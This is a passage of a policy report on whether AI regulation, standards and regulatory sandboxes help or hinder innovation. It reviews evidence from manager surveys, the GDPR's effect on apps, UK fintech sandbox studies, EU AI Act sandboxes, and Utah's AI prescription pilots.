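The managers then said they would use AI in an average of 3.4 business processes over the next year. Reading about the general law reduced that number by 0.55, or about 16%, while reading about the industry's own agency had no statistically significant effect. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important.

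Managers who read about the general law would also put three percentage points more of an AI budget into planning their AI strategy, mostly by spending less on training staff and buying software. The drop in intended adoption was larger in firms with revenue below $10 million, which fits the earlier point about fixed costs.

In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), the journal version of the study, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between attention to ethical issues and intended adoption. That is evidence against the claim that rules improve both. However, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary for Brookings, reports the trade-off in health care and retail but not in the automotive sector.

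The texts differed in more than how specific they were, so the study doesn't establish that specific rules are better for adoption than general ones. Transport managers in the agency group read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and preferred voluntary guidance, so they may have been reacting to a lighter rule. None of the texts described a standard that would tell managers exactly how to comply.

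The result for existing law is more useful here. These managers learned of no new duty, yet their intended adoption fell by at least as much as in the general-law group. Lee and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI. If they are right, a standard that explained how to comply with that law could restore some of the lost adoption. But the managers may instead have disliked being reminded that someone could sue them, and a standard would not necessarily change that.

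The survey took about seven minutes and measured intentions, not actions. It also predates ChatGPT. Managers whose competitors all use AI may now be less willing to hold back because they read a paragraph about regulation.

### Standards and laws in uncertain markets

*The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) uses a survey of German firms to compare how formal standards and regulation relate to innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a firm gets for its effort. In markets with little uncertainty, regulation was associated with higher efficiency and standards with lower. In very uncertain markets, the pattern reversed.

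Their explanation draws on unequal information and regulatory capture, both discussed in the previous section. People who write standards often work in the industry, so they may know a fast-changing market better than a regulator does. AI looks like an uncertain market, so the finding favours standards over detailed legislation.

But the AI Act combines the two. Its harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores them must prove compliance with the Act another way, and the Act carries penalties. The German result does not show which effect would be stronger in this combination. A later review, the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Standards and Innovation* (2025), however, finds that standards help incremental innovation but may restrict radical innovation in volatile markets. Both findings could be true if standards help firms improve known products efficiently but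 make unfamiliar ones harder to launch.

### The data protection law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the main counterexample to the claim that rules help innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

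The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so users may hardly have missed them. The fall in new apps is more worrying because it included future successes, with 40% fewer new apps reaching 100,000 installations. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will become popular, so a rule that discourages weak-looking projects also stops some good ones. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that the long-run benefit to consumers from apps fell by 32%.

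It is unclear whether the GDPR caused the apps to disappear, because the study has no unaffected group for comparison. The law applies to any firm that handles the data of people in the EU. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, so either the law affected developers worldwide or something else did.

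Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) attribute the fall in the number of apps in Google's store to Google's own clean-up. They note that in 2018 Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time, and that the total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way. Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, and that apps which disappeared had received fewer updates. They think the law contributed to both patterns. But Google was removing apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy and apps that had not kept up with its technical requirements, so its clean-up would have produced similar patterns.

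The evidence on new apps is stronger. New app launches fell by about half on Apple's store too, which a clean-up by Google cannot easily explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

That survey also suggests that a clear standard might have helped some developers. When asked what made complying difficult, 36% mentioned not knowing the details of the law, which better guidance could have fixed. But 85% mentioned administrative burdens, and a checklist can add to those.

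*The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2022) found a gentler effect. It used difference-in-differences to compare German firms that said data protection rules affected their innovation with firms that said the rules did not. The affected firms became more active in innovation but shifted from radical to incremental work. Since firms placed themselves in the groups, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also follows existing firms, so it would miss apps that were never launched.

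### Did protection bring more trust and use?

The GDPR was partly meant to build trust in the digital economy, but few firms reported a benefit. In the German data, 4.7% of firms said data protection rules had helped their innovation, and 35.0% said the rules had complicated it. In telecommunications, computing and information services, 14.7% reported help. Blind and colleagues think this could be a sign that these firms welcomed the gain in consumer trust.

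Actual use is a better test than firms' opinions. The Oxford researchers report that app downloads rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018, which seems to contradict the idea that the industry was collapsing. But the number of Android users was growing by about 12% a year, according to figures that Janßen and colleagues cite, so user growth could explain most of the rise without any change in trust.

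A survey in which people say they want AI rules, or would trust a regulated chatbot more, would also leave the question open. A difference-in-differences study of how much people actually use regulated and unregulated AI services would be more informative.

### From compliance to less harm

None of these studies counted injuries, wrongful rejections or other harm. The managers rated safety as more important, but nobody checked whether their AI systems became safer. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Their estimate of a 32% loss to consumers doesn't include the value of that added privacy. The AI Act has no record to examine yet because its high-risk duties have not begun.

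A quality management standard may achieve little on its own. The hiring company could follow every procedure, record that its tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women, decide that the gap is acceptable, and sell the tool unchanged. A standard that set a maximum gap would force it to improve the tool or withdraw it. But such a limit is harder to agree on, and the wrong measure could make the tool worse at choosing people for some jobs.

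A fairly simple direct test would be to send matched fictitious applications through hiring tools before and after their makers adopt a standard, and to do the same with tools whose makers have not adopted it. The makers that adopt first are probably more careful, so researchers would need to compare how fast the gap in shortlisting rates between matched applications shrinks in each group of tools, rather than its size at a single date.

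## What did sandboxes for financial technology achieve?

In a sandbox, the regulator works with one firm at a time, rather than setting a standard that shows every firm in advance how to comply. The idea comes from financial technology, or fintech, such as payment apps and automated investment advice. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. By 2020 there were 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, according to the World Bank's *Four years and counting*.

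### How the UK scheme works

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* list five conditions for admission. The product must be meant for the UK market and fall within the FCA's remit, it must be genuinely new, and it must offer customers a better deal, such as a lower price. The firm must be ready to test, with a plan, enough resources and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. The firm must also need the sandbox's help, so having plenty of compliance staff or a product that fits easily into the existing rules counts against it.

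A firm normally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can sell regulated financial services in the UK. Most start-ups in the sandbox receive a restricted version, which limits them to the volume of business in their test plan. The FCA can also waive particular rules, give individual guidance, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. A case officer helps the firm design its test, which usually lasts about six months. The firm then submits a final report and, if it wants to carry on, applies to have the restrictions lifted, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The FCA admitted firms in cohorts at first, but since 2021 they have been able to apply at any time, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*.

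Every firm needs a plan for ending its test with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives several examples. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or else lend the customer 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made that firm hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. A firm testing fully automated financial advice gave customers their recommendations at once but told them not to act until a qualified adviser had checked the advice. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds of any money lost in transit.

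The FCA's sandbox lowered barriers to entry but did not remove them. Many firms that wanted to underwrite insurance could not meet the FCA's minimum requirements even for a small test, and their alternative was to work with an established insurer. Banks refused to give accounts to other firms, a problem the FCA could not fix by waiving its own rules.

146 firms applied to the first two cohorts, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. The FCA called these results early signs of success, but firms that can satisfy all five criteria might have launched and found investors without the sandbox.

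### Did the firms raise more money?

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from that of selection, using data on UK fintechs from 2014 to 2019. It estimates that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any capital by 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

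The method compares firms that entered the sandbox at different times. For early 2018, for example, it can compare firms that had entered in November 2016 with firms that would not enter until July 2018. The FCA selected both groups, so its preference for certain kinds of firm cannot explain the difference between them. The working-paper version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), applies this method to 56 firms from the first five cohorts. On average, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money in a given quarter, and entry added 3.1 percentage points. If each quarter is independent, the chance of raising money within a year increases from about 22% to about 32%.

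Cornelli and colleagues also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and chief executive's gender. This comparison gave almost the same estimate of the increase in capital, 15.1%.

The 15% estimate depends partly on the unit used for the amounts raised. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, this measure rises by 0.7 if the amounts are in millions of dollars, and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. But statistical models designed for data with many zeros also gave positive estimates, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

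Most of the gain went to young firms, and firms at least five years old gained little. After entering the sandbox, firms attracted more first-time investors, and a larger share of their investors came from the United States. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm, and that its case officers make the rules easier for inexperienced managers to understand.

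The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after firms entered the sandbox and faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues interpret the sudden rise as a sign that admission works like a certificate of quality. This fits the theory that approval reassures people who can't judge a product themselves, although here those people are investors rather than customers. Because the rise came so early, much of the money arrived before the tests could have shown whether the products were safe. The FCA now discourages firms from applying just to get its endorsement.

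### A second study finds no such gain

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and came to a different conclusion. They matched each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms averaged about 22 employees, compared with 11 at the matched firms, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise capital in any quarter. But the researchers found no significant improvement in funding or size after firms entered the sandbox. They conclude that the FCA's choice of firms matters more than what happens to them in the sandbox.

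The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Comparison group | Later entrants; separately, 158 similar outsiders | 38 similar outsiders; separately, later entrants |
| What the main analysis adjusts for | All lasting differences between individual firms | Industry, age and location |
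| Share of quarters in which sandbox firms raised money | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Change in the chance of raising money after entry | Up 3.1 percentage points | Down 1.4 points, give or take about 7 |

The last row matters most. Hellmann and colleagues studied so few firms that their margin of error easily includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. Their study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

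The samples also differ more than one would expect, given that both cover the same five cohorts. Hellmann and colleagues combined several databases and left out firms more than seven years old at entry, and their sandbox firms raised money almost three times as often as those in Cornelli and colleagues' sample. Hellmann and colleagues also followed firms for up to three years after entry. Cornelli and colleagues had data only to mid-2019, so they observed the later cohorts mainly in the first few quarters after entry, when the effect is strongest. If the effect fades after two years, a three-year average will make it look smaller. Hellmann and colleagues also point out that, unlike them, Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics.

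Selection could still explain part of the gain that Cornelli and colleagues found. The FCA admits firms when they have a finished plan and are ready for customers, which is also a good time to look for investors. A firm might therefore raise money soon after entering even if the sandbox does nothing. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding before entry, and few systematic differences between the cohorts. These findings make selection a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because a firm may plan its application and its next funding round for the same few months.

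Rejected applicants would be a better comparison group. The FCA received 375 applications to the first five cohorts and accepted 131, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. Neither study used the other 244, perhaps because the FCA keeps applications confidential, but the FCA could do the comparison itself.

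### Did other firms gain too?

Hellmann and colleagues found some evidence that sandbox firms attracted investors to their competitors, and no sign that they drew investors away. When one more firm from an industry entered the sandbox, about 9% more high-growth start-ups appeared in that industry two quarters later, and about 4% more firms raised capital a year later. These figures exclude the sandbox firms. There was no similar rise in the quarters before entry, which suggests the FCA was not simply choosing firms from industries that were already growing quickly.

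A plausible reason is that competitors can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of the UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which sells shares in start-ups to the public. It agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Founders of later, similar platforms knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method, and didn't have to pay to find out.

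This is the best evidence that a sandbox can speed up a whole industry, but it is not very strong. The funding result was significant in only one of the four quarters after entry, and the chance that at least one of four would look significant by luck is almost one in five. The result for new start-ups is statistically stronger, but it covers only 23 industries. It also counts only companies that a commercial database classed as high-growth, so we can learn little from it about entrants that failed early.

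There is also some evidence from other countries. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reports that Goo and Heo (2020) found that sandboxes help fintechs attract venture capital. But comparisons between countries need caution, because a government may open a sandbox just when its fintech industry is starting to grow. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed its own sandbox programmes in 2022 and judged them ineffective. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare* acknowledges this verdict, although it argues for such schemes.

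### Were customers any safer?

No study appears to have counted complaints, losses or compensation claims among sandbox firms' customers after testing. Cornelli and colleagues measured funding, survival and patents, and wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. Hellmann and colleagues measured funding, company size and the number of new firms. *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (Dardykina, 2025) found that nobody had yet comprehensively evaluated whether sandboxes work.

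The FCA's 2017 report comes closest to answering this question, but it mostly describes procedures. Every test followed the standard safeguards, and one firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up. A few tests also measured benefits. In one, customers with a new savings product saved significantly more than a comparable group without it. In another, a firm sent money to South Africa at rates 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. These results are encouraging, but they come from small trials with extra protection and don't show what happened after the restrictions were lifted.

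The spillovers make this gap more important. If a sandbox attracts many new firms that never enter it, most of their customers will use products that were not tested under supervision. These products are not necessarily dangerous, because the firms still need ordinary authorisation. But a safety record that covers only sandbox firms would leave out a large part of the scheme's effect.

Allen, a law professor and one of the main critics of sandboxes, argues that there is evidence that they benefit participating firms, but none on whether those firms' products are good for anyone else. In *Sandbox Boundaries* (2019), Allen accepted that relaxing consumer protection might be justified if it taught regulators enough about new technology. By 2025 Allen doubted that it did, because sandbox firms are not typical of the market, regulators can share only some of what they learn, and close cooperation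 with firms makes regulatory capture more likely.

Allen's criticism is strongest for schemes that suspend important rules. It applies less well to the UK, where firms must still meet the conditions for authorisation and the FCA often adds safeguards that it doesn't require of ordinary firms. Nobody has measured whether those safeguards make up for the rules the FCA relaxes.

Defenders reply that supervised tests can reveal problems while few people can be hurt. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, adds that a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly, whereas legislation may be out of date before it takes effect. Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out in *Innovation will stall without a regulatory fintech sandbox* that firms would still have to compensate customers they harmed. But they can do so only if they have the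 money, which is why the demands for extra capital and guaranteed refunds matter. In 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the FCA's sandbox or its advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. In testimony to Maryland legislators, Knight (2022) accepted that sandboxes can put both consumers and competition at risk, but argued that careful design can reduce those risks.

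Researchers could fill at least part of the gap by comparing complaints per thousand customers at sandbox firms with those at similar firms that the FCA rejected for the sandbox but later authorised in the ordinary way. If the sandbox improves safety, sandbox firms should have fewer complaints, or at least less serious ones.

### What it costs and who gets in

Giving firms individual attention is expensive. In 2019 the World Bank and CGAP, a financial inclusion group based there, surveyed regulators in 28 countries and found that a sandbox may cost over $1 million to run (CGAP, *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*). If a regulator spends $1 million and admits 14 firms, each place costs about $71,000. Allen notes that the running costs unpleasantly surprised many of the regulators that rushed to copy the UK. A small agency may also have to staff its sandbox with people who would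 otherwise supervise the rest of the market.

CGAP advises regulators to consider cheaper options first, because most new products don't need a live test before launch. One is an innovation hub, an office that answers firms' questions but doesn't supervise tests. The World Bank describes hubs as less demanding to run than sandboxes. Dardykina reports that by October 2023 the EU had 41 hubs and 14 sandboxes. If most of a sandbox's benefit comes from clear answers about the rules, a hub could provide much of it to many more firms. If it comes from the FCA's stamp of approval, a hub would not help much, because investors would learn nothing from a firm having asked a question.

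Sandboxes are also hard to run across borders. In 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, invited firms to run tests in several countries at once. Applicants had to meet the criteria of each country they chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. Allen notes that there has been no second round.

Applications to the UK's sandbox rose from 52 in the year to March 2025 to 142 the next year, while the number of firms accepted fell from 16 to 14. The most common reasons for refusal were that a firm didn't need the FCA's support or that its product wasn't genuinely innovative, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures. Some of the refused firms could get help elsewhere. But because the sandbox now accepts only about one applicant in ten, it can speed up the industry only if other firms learn from those it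 accepts.

In November, the FCA (2026) published newer, combined figures for its sandbox and advice service. AI featured in 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025, and 92% of the firms were using the services for the first time. The FCA also runs separate schemes for testing AI. About 70% of sandbox applications came from firms no more than two years old, the group that should gain most if Cornelli and colleagues are right.

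The FCA also reported that around 71% of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. This preliminary figure has no comparison group, and it includes recent participants that have had little time to fail. The FCA is still checking how many of the surviving firms offer the product they tested.

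## What have the first AI sandboxes shown?

The UK's financial sandbox combined advice on meeting the rules with temporary relief from some of them. AI sandboxes tend to focus on one or the other. European ones mostly help firms comply with rules that stay in force, while American ones suspend rules that would otherwise forbid a product.

A firm that gets advice in a sandbox could often have launched without it, so supporters have to show that the sandbox saved time. When a state instead suspends a ban, the product reaches customers sooner, and supporters have to show that those customers are as safe as before.

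### What the EU's AI Act offers a firm

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, although several countries can share one. A firm that joins agrees with the national authority on a plan for what it will test, how, and for how long. The authority advises the firm on its legal duties and helps it look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a serious risk appears and nobody can reduce it, the authority can stop the test.

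Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authorities may not fine the firm for breaking the Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws if the agency responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. But the firm must still pay for any damage its test does to other people.

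The protection from fines does little for a firm testing in a laboratory, because the firm has few duties under the Act to break. Most of those duties begin only when a system goes on sale or into use, which happens after the sandbox. The protection matters more under data protection law, which applies as soon as a firm processes personal data.

When a firm leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and learned. Inspectors who later check the product must count this report in its favour, to speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent". The report could help the maker of diagnostic software, which usually needs approval from an outside inspector. It would help the hiring company in the earlier example less, because that company judges its own compliance and has no inspection to speed up. The company could still show the report to a nervous customer.

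The next four articles fill in the details:

- Article 58 makes sandboxes free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs, and gives authorities three months to decide on an application. Taking part must have the same legal effect in every EU country, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* sets out.
- Article 59 lets firms in a sandbox reuse personal data that somebody collected for another purpose, if the project serves an important public interest such as health and cannot work with anonymous data.
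- Article 60 lets firms test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, with one possible extension.
- Article 61 requires the informed consent of the people in such tests.

Article 60 gives firms an alternative to the sandbox. The hiring company could test its tool on consenting applicants for six months with an approved plan but without regular advice. Firms that are confident they already meet the rules will probably prefer this, leaving the sandboxes with less confident firms. If so, comparing the two groups' later safety records would make the sandboxes look worse than they are.

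### A later deadline and few sandboxes

The sandboxes were originally due to open by 2 August 2026, the same day the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. The July amendment moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the change in May.

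That sandbox was probably Spain's. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain's was running, five countries were building one, and four more had said they would. The total depends on what counts as a sandbox. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already described Denmark's as operational that May, but it grew out of data protection law and so may not have counted as a sandbox under the AI Act.

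The new dates could still leave some companies little time in a sandbox before their duties begin. Suppose a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the hiring company applies at once. If the authority replies on its deadline of 2 November 2027, the company would have one month in the sandbox before its duties begin on 2 December. A maker of AI for medical devices, whose duties start in August 2028, would have nine months.

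Policymakers will also have to wait for results. Authorities must submit their first annual report one year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opened its sandbox in August 2027 would report in August 2028, eight months after the duties for hiring tools begin. These reports must cover incidents and good practice, and authorities must publish at least a summary.

The amendment also allows the European Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox for the whole EU. It would cover AI systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they are built on, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own language model.

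On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). They recommended that countries set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidential information, plan how a product will reach the market after its test, and have procedures for ending experiments that could cause harm. They also encouraged cross-border tests and joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Unlike the AI Act's scheme, the recommendation allows for sandboxes that grant temporary exemptions from legal requirements.

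The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If several countries exempt firms from the same rule and nothing goes wrong, the EU has a reason to drop the rule. That argument depends on good evidence from the tests, so the guidance on evaluation may be the most important part of the recommendation. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposal, according to a Dutch government file in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

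### Germany's trial run

The most detailed account of an AI Act sandbox comes from a trial run in Germany. In May 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, began a seven-month project with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. Two companies developing medical devices with AI spent about five months in a simulated sandbox.

In the pilot, the authorities worked through the law with each company, mainly where the AI Act overlaps with the rules on medical devices and data protection. According to the final report, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, they did not test anything because both products were at an early stage and neither company had data it could lawfully use for a test. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

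The pilot was still useful. It showed that companies mainly want to know how regulators will interpret the rules, and that they worry a lot about keeping their information confidential. It also led the authorities to suggest strict conditions for admission. A firm should have a legal question that a lawyer could not simply answer, and the answer should interest other firms too. The product should be advanced enough to test but unfinished enough to change, a condition the pilot's own two products would have struggled to meet.

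The report does not estimate time or money saved. It could not have measured harm, since no patient used either product, or shown an effect on speed, since it covered only two companies and had no comparison group. The authorities did not present it as such a test. They say a sandbox's legal value lies more in finding general solutions to legal obstacles than in speeding up decisions on individual products. That aim is more modest than Article 57's, which includes faster access to the EU market.

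### Spain and Norway

Spain started its pilot in 2022, before the Act was law, and accepted 12 high-risk systems into its sandbox in 2025. According to Marcelin, that experience helped the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the Act. If the guidelines are good, they could do more for speed than the sandbox, because thousands of firms can read them. They also came out while most of the official standards were still in draft and firms had little other guidance.

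Marcelin reports how many systems took part and what the authority published, but does not compare the 12 systems with similar ones outside the sandbox. A good first test would be whether firms that used the guidelines finished their paperwork sooner and whether inspectors later found fewer faults in it.

Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox since 2021, and many of its projects involve AI. The sandbox offers advice but cannot suspend European data protection law. The authority publishes a report on each project, so firms outside the sandbox can learn from it.

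A sandbox may be right not to speed up a project, as one case in Norway shows. The country's welfare agency, NAV, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave so that it could avoid calling them to unnecessary meetings. The data protection authority thought NAV could probably use such a tool, but doubted that existing law clearly allowed it to train the model on so many people's records. NAV learned this before putting the system into use. The project would look disappointing if judged by products launched, but it may have protected many people's privacy and saved NAV from building a system it could not lawfully keep.

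### The British schemes

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for software that counts as a medical device. It chose five products for the first phase, which ended in 2025. One was a Philips tool that drafts part of a radiologist's report, and another, from Lenus Health, predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse. The MHRA used the products to study problems its rules did not handle well, such as language models that generate false information and software whose accuracy falls after a hospital installs it.

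The second phase took seven more products. The MHRA opened a third in October 2026 and a scheme for mental health products in November.

A company that completes the Airlock still has to go through the normal approval process, though it should know better what evidence to bring. To find out whether this saves time, the MHRA could compare how long Airlock products and similar ones take to get approval, and how often the companies in each group have to send in missing evidence. Companies in the Airlock have chosen to work on unusually hard problems, so even finding no difference might be a success.

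The Financial Conduct Authority has separate schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in 2025, gives firms computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are nearly ready to use AI with customers, and the first group included large banks such as NatWest and Monzo. Big banks can afford their own lawyers and computers, so they probably joined for reassurance about what the regulator will accept.

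### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements go further, because they let software do something that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Their terms can include compensation for users, lower fines, or time for a firm to fix a violation before the state penalises it. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the first agreement, in 2024, was with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and the second, in 2025, was with Dentacor, for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

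Utah's January 2026 agreement with Doctronic covers medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The software can renew 30-, 60- or 90-day supplies for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In October, Utah approved a second scheme, in which software from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review loosens in three stages and that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

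| | Renewals (Doctronic) | New acne prescriptions (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months from signing | 12 months from launch |
| A physician approves in advance | The first 250 renewals in each class of drug | All prescriptions for the first 100 patients |
| A physician reviews afterwards | About 10% of renewals, chosen at random | All decisions up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |
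| Price to the patient | $4 per renewal | From $4.99 a month |

A new prescription is harder than a renewal because the software has to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment. To help compensate, Utah chose a mild condition and low-risk treatments, and added the middle stage, in which the software acts alone but a physician still reviews every case.

The acne agreement leaves in force every law it does not waive. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a patient physically injured by the software can still seek compensation under those laws. The clause mentions only physical harm, so it does not offer the same assurance to a patient whose medical details leak.

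### What the physician reviews can reveal

The stages are a sensible way to limit harm, but they produce less information about safety than one might expect. While a physician approves each prescription in advance, the physician will catch many of the software's mistakes, so an absence of harm in that stage shows only that the software and a physician are safe together. It is more useful to know how often the physician overruled the software and how serious the mistakes would have been.

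If Doctronic's software agrees with physicians 99% of the time, as the company reports, a physician checking 250 renewals should disagree with two or three. Some disagreements won't matter, and in others the software may be right. But 100,000 renewals would produce about 1,000 disagreements, so the state needs to know what kind they are.

Small numbers are also a problem. If one acne patient in 200 has a bad reaction that a dermatologist would have foreseen, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients will have one, and about an 8% chance that none of the first 500 will. The second stage is therefore much more informative than the first, provided that somebody asks the patients how they are weeks later, because a physician who only rereads the software's decisions will not find out about a rash.

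Random samples are good for estimating how common a mistake is but poor at catching individual cases. If Doctronic's software makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there will be about ten errors in 10,000 renewals, and a 10% sample will probably include one of them. A pharmacist or the patient's own doctor would have to catch the other nine.

Utah's medical licensing board "strongly" recommended suspending the renewal pilot in its April letter of concern, when the pilot had been running for about three months, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Neither the board nor the state's AI office is an ideal judge of the results. The board has relevant expertise, but its members belong to a profession whose work the software could replace. The AI office created the programme and would like it to succeed.

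One dispute is about what information the software needs. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether a renewal should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. A patient's doctor may, for example, have recently found a kidney problem that makes her usual dose unsafe. If she doesn't mention it to the software, only the record would reveal it. The memo weighs such advantages against how much information American health care workers usually have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the pilot makes patients less safe, because a busy clinic may also renew a prescription without reading the whole file.

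The comparison also has to include patients who would otherwise have gone without medicine. Suppose 1,000 people use the software, 50 of them would have run out of medicine while waiting for a clinic, and the software wrongly renews five prescriptions that a clinic would have stopped. Patients are safer only if the 50 gaps in treatment would have done more damage than the five unsuitable renewals. That might be true for a blood pressure drug but false for a drug that needs regular blood tests, so a single error rate for the whole pilot would hide the difference.

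Around January 2027, the state has to decide whether to extend the Doctronic agreement, change it or let it end. To check its promise that safety would not change, the state would need figures for ordinary renewals as well as for those handled by the software.

### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Texas has written a similar idea into a general AI law, which took effect in January 2026. A firm can test an AI system for up to 36 months, and the state may not punish it for breaking rules the state has waived. Firms must report every quarter on how well the system performs, how they are reducing risks, and what users think of it. These reports could show whether a product is improving, but the state could tell whether it is safer than similar products outside the sandbox only by collecting the same figures for those products.

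The federal government is moving in the same direction. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports AI sandboxes throughout the country. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the White House's science and technology office for waivers from federal rules. Each waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it for a total of up to ten years. Congress has not passed the bill.

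Supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and block useful products by accident. For example, a rule may require a human signature because nobody imagined software could do the job. Under the bill, a company would have to explain the risks and how it would reduce them. Congress could use the results to see which rules are out of date.

The bill's critics include the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The bill's ten years are long enough for a company to build a large business under an exemption, and by then its customers and employees would press Congress to keep the exemption. Utah's 12 months give a firm much less time to build that support.

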